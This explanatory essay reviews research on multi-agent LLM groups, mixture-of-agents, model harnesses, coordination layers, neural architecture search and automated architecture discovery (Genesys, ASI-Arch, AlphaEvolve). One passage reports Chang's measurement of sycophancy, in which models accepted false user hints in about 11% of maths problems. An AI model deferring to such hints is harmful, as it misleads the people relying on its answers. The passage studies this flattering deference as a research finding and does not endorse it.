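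Picking the best of four groups makes the groups look better than they are. Across all groups and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The gain on command-line tasks is about one extra success in 160 attempts, since eight models each tried 20 tasks.

The transcripts show why the results differ so much. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings and assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and often didn't get far with any of them.

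The Minecraft tasks required a sequence of steps that each depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so neither of those jobs needed its own agent.

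Kim and colleagues conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their strictest analysis, which accounts for the use of only six benchmarks, confirms that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but not that adding agents helps less on those tasks. Office tasks are also an exception, since the decentralised group did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

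#### Was the computation equal?

Kim and colleagues say they gave groups and single agents the same total budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, and these statements are hard to reconcile. Single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens by the paper's measure, and centralised groups 21.5, although their success rates were nearly equal at 46.6% and 46.3%. The implied ratio of tokens used is

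$$\frac{46.3/21.5}{46.6/67.7}\approx3.1$$

If the groups did use more computation, their losses at planning are even more striking. The finance result would also be less certain, since a single agent might have improved too with three times as many tokens. The finance gain is probably too large to come from extra computation alone, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it does.

#### More agents, or different ones

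Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the work of coordination grew too. They fitted the number of turns $T$ that a group of $n$ agents needs as

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

Six agents would need about 69 turns and ten would need about 157, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. In tests of up to nine agents with two Gemini models, the groups generally stopped improving before they reached nine. With the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents. Larger groups with better coordination methods might behave differently.

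Mixing models helped little when Kim and colleagues tested 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models, some from different companies, on the web research task. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher, which the team attributes mostly to the stronger member. But these were general models differing in overall ability, whereas the patchwork hypothesis depends on specialists with different skills.

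### Several models, or one model several times

Researchers have tested specialists more directly by combining their answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several models answer a question, then gave all the answers to further models to combine. Their system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%. The system generated many answers for each question, so part of its advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

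Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by comparing one answer from each of six models with six answers from the best of those models. The same model combined the answers in both cases.

| What the combining model received | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the best model's own score) | 53.1% |
| One answer from each of six models | 59.1% |
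| Six answers from the best model | 65.7% |

Asking the best model repeatedly therefore improved results about twice as much as mixing models did. Both methods used the same number of answers but not exactly the same amount of computation, since the six models differ in size.

Li and colleagues then tried three small specialist models, for general knowledge, code and maths, on a test that mixed the three subjects, using the general-knowledge model to combine the answers. Combining six answers from the code model, the best single model overall, gave an average score of 59.69%. The best mixture, three answers each from the maths and code models, scored 60.04%, only 0.35 points higher.

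When Li and colleagues sent each question to the right specialist and took all six answers from it, the score rose to 62.73%. Three specialists can therefore handle a wider range of questions than any one of them, but delegating each question to one specialist worked better than combining their answers. The researchers told the system each question's subject, which a real router would sometimes misidentify. This kind of group also wouldn't pass the patchwork test, since a single specialist supplied all the answers to each question.

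Mixing did worse mainly because it brought in weaker answers. To measure this, Li and colleagues fitted a line to about 70 mixtures for each subject:

$$t=\alpha q+\beta d+\gamma$$

Here $t$ is the combined score, $q$ is quality, measured as the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers, and $d$ is the diversity of those answers. With $q$ and $d$ on the same scale, $\alpha$ was between 2.6 and 4.7 and $\beta$ between 1.4 and 2.8. Diversity helped, but quality helped more in every subject. For example, once 30 answers from one model had been combined, adding a second model of similar quality raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

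The models in these experiments are old and mostly small, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But a group of different models should still have to beat repeated use of its best member, and many reported gains come from comparing the group with only a single answer.

### A strategy the model learned for itself

In some systems, the harness adds a strategy rather than other models. OpenAI's *o1-ioi* competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model produced many candidate programs, and human-designed code grouped them and selected which to submit.

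*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o3, a later OpenAI model, on the same six problems. o3 scored higher than o1-ioi without using the hand-built strategy, and it passed the threshold for a gold medal with 50 submissions. It had learned during training to check its own work, for instance by writing a simple but slow program and comparing its output with that of a faster one. If the fast program returns 12 for a small test case and the slow one, which tries every possibility, returns 13, at least one is wrong, and the slow one is easier to trust because it is simpler.

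o3 learned to do part of the checking that people had designed for o1-ioi, and did it without instructions. This shows that a skill can move from the harness into the model's weights. But o3 was also a newer model with more recent training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of its higher score came from the learned strategy. It also doesn't show that a hand-built strategy would have been useless to o3.

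Later work suggests that such strategies can still help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. Their harness generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models that were trained specifically for these contests but still ran inside a loop that repeatedly refined their solutions. Developers seem to build new strategies around a model even after it has learned some of the old ones.

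### The same model in two harnesses

A harness can also make a large difference without supplying a strategy. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of one model in two harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long history with the aim of keeping the important parts.

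| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum effort. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. At maximum effort, the test also cost less with the Provider Adapter, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness.

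OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest this explanation.

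Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 98.6% must come from the harness. But the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol remained far from a perfect score with similar settings. The ability to work out an unfamiliar game therefore seems to lie mainly in the weights, while the harness determines whether the model can build on what it has already worked out.

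This makes comparisons between models easy to get wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is still large, but much of the reported difference came from changing the test conditions.

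Neither harness adds another model, so the result supports giving a model a good memory rather than combining it with other models. In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat, for predicting how guards would move, and for checking its predictions against the game. This resembles Drexler's service that develops new services, but here one fairly general model made all the parts.

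### Does general intelligence need a coordination layer?

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models lack control over the knowledge they already have. He compares the patterns in a trained model to fish in an ocean. The right ones are there, but something has to bait the hook for them and throw back the rest. This resembles Newell's complaint that psychology lacked a theory of control.

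Chang proposes a separate layer with four levels of control:

1. Semantic anchoring uses context to bring out the right patterns. In one of his tests, two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition were enough to make leading models answer 11 to "8 − 3".
2. Verification checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer.
3. Persistence records decisions and the reasons for them, so that the system can go back and revise them.
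4. Governance manages debate between agents and decides when to answer, reconsider or refuse.

His main evidence concerns *sycophancy*, which here means accepting a false hint from the user. On 100 maths problems with misleading hints, he reports a sycophancy rate of 11.4% for GPT-5.1 alone and zero with his coordination system. The system still accepted 88% of valid hints. A separate judge, which was not given the correct answer, compared the model's reasoning with its answer and made the model try again if the two conflicted.

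The result is promising, but the test is small and comes from Chang's own research. The judge and the retries also take extra computation, so a fairer comparison would let GPT-5.1 answer several times and choose its most common answer.

Chang also describes a test that could prove him wrong. It uses CausalT5k, a benchmark of causal reasoning with three levels. The lowest level has questions about what can be concluded from observations, such as whether patients who took a drug recovered more often. The middle level has questions about what would happen if a doctor gave the drug to everyone. The highest level has *counterfactual* questions, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

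On the benchmark's safety measure, leading models scored at least 96% at the lowest level, but at the highest their scores ranged from 20% for GPT-5.2 to 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo. Chang predicts that more scaling or more reinforcement learning on reasoning won't bring a model's scores at the two levels within 10 points of each other unless the model also has an external coordination layer. He would accept a counterexample on this benchmark or a comparable one as refuting the prediction. He also expects that adding the layer to an unchanged model would close most of the gap.

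This is a clearer test than most theories of general intelligence offer. Chang's central claim would be false if a model closed the gap without a separate layer. Failure by every model would be less conclusive, because the cause might be a lack of suitable training data rather than a lack of coordination. His figures for the highest level also come from only 100 examples.

The layer may not have to be separate, since o3 learned in training to do some of the checking that people had previously built around a model. At least in programming, where a computer can test the answer, o3's checks ran actual programs and could expose mistakes. This is evidence against Chang's argument that such training produces only a fluent imitation of deliberation. Counterfactual questions usually have no such test, so an external judge may remain useful longer for those.

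## Can the search for combinations be automated?

People designed Chang's coordination layer and almost every other arrangement of parts described so far. Because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly, researchers have also tried to automate the search. In *neural architecture search* (NAS), a program looks for a good network design. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, date the first attempts to the late 1980s, though most of the work came after 2017.

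### A space, a search method and a test

A NAS system needs a *search space* (the designs it may choose from), a method for picking candidates, and a way to estimate how good each one is. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the space, the aim is to solve

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;L_{\text{val}}\bigl(w^*(a),a\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(a)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,a)$$

The system trains each candidate design $a$ to find its best weights $w^*(a)$, then compares the trained candidates on data it held back from training.

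One popular search space comes from DARTS, a method for designing image networks. People fix the overall network, which is a stack of repeated *cells*, and the program designs the cell. A cell has eight connections, and each can be any of eight operations, such as a type of convolution. Even if the wiring stays the same, the number of possible cells is

$$8^8=16{,}777{,}216$$

Testing every design for the first cell would take about 1,900 years at an hour of training each. DARTS also designs a second cell, which shrinks the image, and this squares the number of possible designs to $2.8\times10^{14}$. White and colleagues estimate that the whole space, including the choice of wiring, contains about $10^{18}$ designs.

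The search method can be as simple as random choice. Evolutionary methods change the best designs found so far. DARTS starts with a weighted mixture of all eight operations on each connection, adjusts the weights using gradients, and then keeps a single operation.

Fully training every candidate is the most reliable test, but the first modern systems needed thousands of GPU-days to do it. Stopping weak candidates early reduces the computation. So does *weight sharing*, in which all the candidates use weights from one large network. With weight sharing, the whole search takes roughly as much computation as training a single design, but the estimates of each candidate's performance are less accurate.

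### Random choices in a well-designed space

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar compared elaborate search methods with random search that stopped weak candidates early. On a standard image test, random search found a network with an error rate of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. The two also performed almost equally on a word-prediction test. DARTS, another method, did better than this version of random search, but random search with weight sharing matched or beat DARTS. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also treats random search as a strong baseline.

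Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, found a likely reason. They ran eight methods on five image datasets and compared the results with designs drawn at random from the same spaces and trained the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random designs did better on average.

They then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%, so searching could add little. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, while changing the training recipe shifted accuracy by more than three points. People had chosen both the recipe and the overall network, and these choices accounted for much of the accuracy that papers had credited to the search.

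A wider search space leaves more for the program to discover, but it contains many more bad designs. White and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human bias and efficiency. They also list tasks on which automated search beat the best human designs, including ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. Such gains don't always carry over to other settings, as Google researchers found when they retested the Evolved Transformer.

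### Genesys and its tree of units

Language models can now write new operations instead of choosing from a fixed set. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, used this ability to search for alternatives to the Transformer block. Their system, Genesys, started from five human designs, including a GPT-style Transformer and Mamba-2.

Genesys represents each block as a tree of *units*. The tree for a GPT block, for example, contains units for attention, the feed-forward network, normalisation and rotary position embeddings. Every unit takes a table of token vectors and a dictionary of extra variables, and returns a table and a dictionary of the same form, so any unit can replace another without causing a shape error.

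The system recombines these trees by *genetic programming*, which treats programs somewhat as breeders treat plants. In a *mutation*, it rewrites one unit of an existing design. In a *crossover*, it builds a new block from the units of two parents. About 75% of its designs were meant to come from mutation, 20% from crossover and 5% from scratch. Each design goes through these steps:

1. The system selects one or two earlier designs, usually ones that scored well at several model sizes.
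2. A language model reads related papers and proposes a change. Another model reviews the proposal and has to rate it at least 4 out of 5.
3. A planner chooses a unit to write, and a coder writes it. Software then checks that the code runs, that gradients reach all its weights and that no token draws on later ones.
4. If the design passes, the system trains a small model with it and adds the test scores to the record.

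Cheng and colleagues call the testing process a *ladder of scales*, in which only some designs move up to each larger size. The last column below assumes six operations per weight per token.

| Weights | Models planned | Training tokens per model | Approximate FLOPs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000 | 0.7 billion | $5.9\times10^{16}$ |
| 31 million | 400 | 1.2 billion | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |
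| 70 million | 150 | 2.1 billion | $8.8\times10^{17}$ |
| 125 million | 40 | 2.5 billion | $1.9\times10^{18}$ |
| 350 million | 5 | 50 billion | $1.1\times10^{20}$ |

By this estimate, the five largest models took more computation than the other 1,590 together. The ladder saves a lot of money, but it can discard a design that becomes good only at a larger size.

#### What the units add

Genesys produced 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 got through training and testing. The team tested which parts of the system mattered by giving several versions of it the same 100 proposals to implement.

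| Version | Valid designs | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 181 |
| Whole block written at once | 73% | 75 |
| No software checks during writing | 30% | 167 |
| Direct prompting | About 6% | 49 |

The paper's headline gain of 86 percentage points compares the full system with direct prompting, so it includes the benefits of planning, checking and retrying. Writing the block unit by unit accounts for 19 points and also made the code more than twice as long. Without unit-by-unit writing, the models often resorted to trivial designs.

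Units help because a model can keep the correct ones and retry only the rest. Suppose a block has five units and a model writes each one correctly half the time. If it writes the whole block at once and starts again after any mistake, it needs $1/0.5^5=32$ attempts on average. If it keeps each correct unit, it needs $5/0.5=10$ attempts on average, each at a single unit.

This is the advantage that clicking dials gave the person opening Simon's safe. But in Genesys, the equivalent of a click shows only that a unit's code works. Researchers can't tell whether the unit makes a better language model until the whole network has been trained.

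Test results helped guide the search. Over the first 300 designs, the average score of recent designs rose by 4.10% with the full system and by 2.20% when the system couldn't use the results. The score rose by 3.37% when the system had no access to research papers, and hardly improved when the system could work only from the five original designs.

#### How good were the designs?

Cheng and colleagues report that their best designs beat known architectures on six of nine benchmarks at 350 million weights. The count comes from comparing the best of five new designs with the best of five human ones on each benchmark. It takes three of the new designs to get all six wins, and none of them beat the best human score on more than three benchmarks. The new design with the highest average, a Transformer variant called Geogate, averaged 61.81%, compared with 61.78% for the GPT design. The other four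 new designs averaged less than GPT.

A difference of 0.03 points is too small to mean much. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, repeat runs of one larger model varied by several times as much. One of the six wins was by only one or two answers on a test with 71 questions. On another test, where each question had two possible answers, GPT scored 68.38% and the random baseline 31.62%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if GPT had given one of the two answers to every question and the baseline had always given the other.

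The team also chose the nine benchmarks from a set of 29 after seeing the results of the search. It kept those on which scores varied and at least one model did clearly better than chance. This sensibly avoids tests that are too hard for small models, but it also favours tests on which some of the new designs happened to do well.

The ranking changed with size, too. At 125 million weights, a design called HMamba had the highest average, 58.39%, against GPT's 57.04%. At 350 million, GPT was ahead by more than a point. Improvements in small models often fail to transfer to larger ones, so these designs might not help a commercial model hundreds of times larger. But the results do show that a program can produce working designs of about the same quality as good human ones.

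Most of the new designs are variations on published ideas. For instance, HMamba adds a hierarchy to Mamba-2, and Geogate replaces a Transformer's attention with a gated version. The models wrote many new units, but they usually started from a human design and could consult papers. Genesys therefore automates much of what Clune called the manual approach.

### ASI-Arch and AlphaEvolve

In July 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues described a similar system called ASI-Arch. It searched for new forms of *linear attention*, which requires computation in proportion to the length of the text. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours, they reported 106 designs that beat their baselines.

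The ASI-Arch team also had a language model classify the sources of the ideas in those designs. It traced nearly half to human papers, most of the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and only about 7% to neither. This classification is rough, but it suggests ASI-Arch mostly refined and recombined known techniques. Its models were small, and the reported gains come from the team's own tests.

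AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has had clearer successes. It uses language models to rewrite a program, runs each version through an automatic test, and builds on the versions that score best. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which applied an algorithm from 1969 twice, needed 49.

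Anyone can check such a result exactly by expanding the algebra. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues soon published a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers. The method is a new building block rather than a rearrangement of existing algorithms.

Google also reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A kernel is easy to test because a computer can quickly time it and compare its output with the old one's. Testing a new kind of attention takes a training run, and even then the result may not hold for a larger model. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore good evidence that automated search works where tests are quick and exact, but much weaker evidence that it will find better architectures.

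### Learning the parts, the learning rules and the lessons

Clune wants to automate much more than the network's design. His proposed AI-generating algorithm has three pillars, and architecture search is only the first.

The second pillar is *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. One method, MAML, searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few training steps. Another trains a recurrent network on many tasks so that it can later learn new ones by updating its internal state while its weights stay fixed.

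The third pillar is to generate the tasks themselves, which Clune considers the hardest part. He doubts that anyone could produce intelligence by rewarding it directly. IQ tests would be useless for breeding intelligence from bacteria, for example, because every bacterium would fail. He prefers an *open-ended* process that keeps producing new challenges, as evolution did when trees created niches for vines and canopy butterflies.

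His team's first attempt, POET, trained simulated robots to cross obstacle courses:

1. It starts with an easy course and trains a robot on it.
2. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots.
4. The robot that does best on the new course starts training there, while training on the old courses continues.

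POET could also move robots between existing courses. When a course's own robot had stopped improving, a robot from another course sometimes made progress because it had learned something useful there. But POET could vary only the roughness of the ground, the gaps and the obstacles, so it could never have produced a robot that did something unrelated, such as playing chess.

The main objection to this approach is the amount of computation it needs. Meta-learning requires training on many tasks to evaluate one learning procedure, and a system that also searches for architectures and tasks multiplies that computation. Evolution took billions of years across an entire planet. Clune accepts that the manual path uses computation more efficiently, which gives it an advantage while computation is scarce. He replies that deep networks also required a lot of computation in 2010, and that researchers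 may find shortcuts that evolution lacked. He also expects an AI-generating algorithm to need fewer hand-chosen building blocks, though it would still need some, such as the kinds of neuron to use.

Clune's evidence for the first pillar was that automated searches had set records in image recognition. The results from random search weaken that evidence, because people had already built so much into the search spaces.

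His later work relies more on language models. He helped develop the AI Scientist, which proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. In 2025, he and Jenny Zhang led work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Its changes included better editing tools and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The underlying language model stayed the same, so this was a search over harnesses, and the agent's general knowledge came from ordinary pretraining.

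### Programs that build their own libraries

A search becomes easier if the system can save what it finds and use it again. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with small programs. It repeats three stages:

1. It tries to solve a set of tasks by searching for short programs.
2. It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds them to its library as new functions.
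3. It trains a neural network, on past solutions and on random programs made from the library, to guess which functions a new task will need.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the $n$th largest, and finally to sort. The sorting program would have needed 32 function calls if written in the original language. The team estimated that a blind search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

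As a smaller example of the saving, suppose a language has ten functions and a task needs six of them in a row. A blind search has to cover $10^6$ candidates. If the library holds four of those steps as one function, the program needs only three steps, chosen from 11 functions, which leaves $11^3=1{,}331$ candidates. But if the library grows to 1,000 functions, three steps allow $10^9$ candidates, which is worse than having no library. Each stored function adds an option at every step, so it has to be useful often enough to justify the larger search.

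DreamCoder deals with this by storing a function only if it makes the whole collection of programs shorter. In a simplified version, a six-symbol piece that occurs in three programs takes 18 symbols, while storing it once and calling it three times takes nine. If only one program uses the piece, storing and calling it takes seven symbols instead of six, so the system doesn't store it.

Newer systems have language models write the library, often without such a strict rule. In 2024, Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined two of them, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, on mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover stores *lemmas*, small proven results that might help to prove others, and TroVE stores Python functions. The papers introducing them had reported better scores, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the systems very rarely reused anything from their libraries. The gains seemed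 to come mostly from correcting mistakes and choosing among several answers.

A closer study of LEGO-Prover in 2025 found no sign that it directly reused the lemmas in its library, and evidence against the idea that it adapted them to new problems. Its advantage over simply prompting the model also disappeared once both had the same computing budget. A growing library can look like accumulated knowledge even if the system gets nothing from it, so developers need to count how often its entries reappear in later solutions.

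By that measure, Genesys has a mixed record. Units appeared in about five designs on average, but the median was only one. Rotary position embeddings and a standard kind of normalisation, both human inventions, were among the most common units.

### What remains expensive when code is cheap

Coding agents can do much of the work that makes a method hard to add to existing software. If a change requires 600 edits across 20 models, an agent can make them, although someone still has to review and maintain the result. Genesys used language models from 2024, and each design cost an average of $28.63, including the proposal and the code.

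The tests by Zhao and colleagues in 2026 give a measure of the remaining costs. At Genesys's average, writing the code for all 171 pairs of their changes would cost about $4,900. If a chip costs $2 an hour, training the pairs at 1.2 billion weights, for 16 hours each on eight chips, would cost

$$171\times16\times8\times\$2\approx\$44{,}000$$

At 3 billion weights, it would cost about $394,000. Free code would therefore save about 10% of the total at the smaller size and 1% at the larger. Trying three learning rates for each pair, to test unfamiliar combinations fairly, would triple the training cost.

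Working code can also fail later. In Genesys's main run, 6.3% of designs failed before training, and another 9.7% failed during training or testing. The team also left out hardware-specific techniques such as FlashAttention because they were too complicated to evaluate automatically. A promising design might therefore need a fast kernel before it is practical to train at a larger size.

Better predictions of which designs to test would save more than cheaper code, but the ratings Genesys's language models gave to proposals had almost no correlation with how well the finished designs performed. The comparison covers only proposals that passed review, so the reviewers may still have removed some bad ones. The team also tried to predict a design's performance, in four bands, from a list of its units. Its predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common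 band.

Agents can make up for poor guesses by running many cheap tests, as Prime Intellect's agents did in 2026 with about 10,000 runs on the nanoGPT speedrun. That many runs is affordable when each takes minutes, but not when each trains a leading commercial model.
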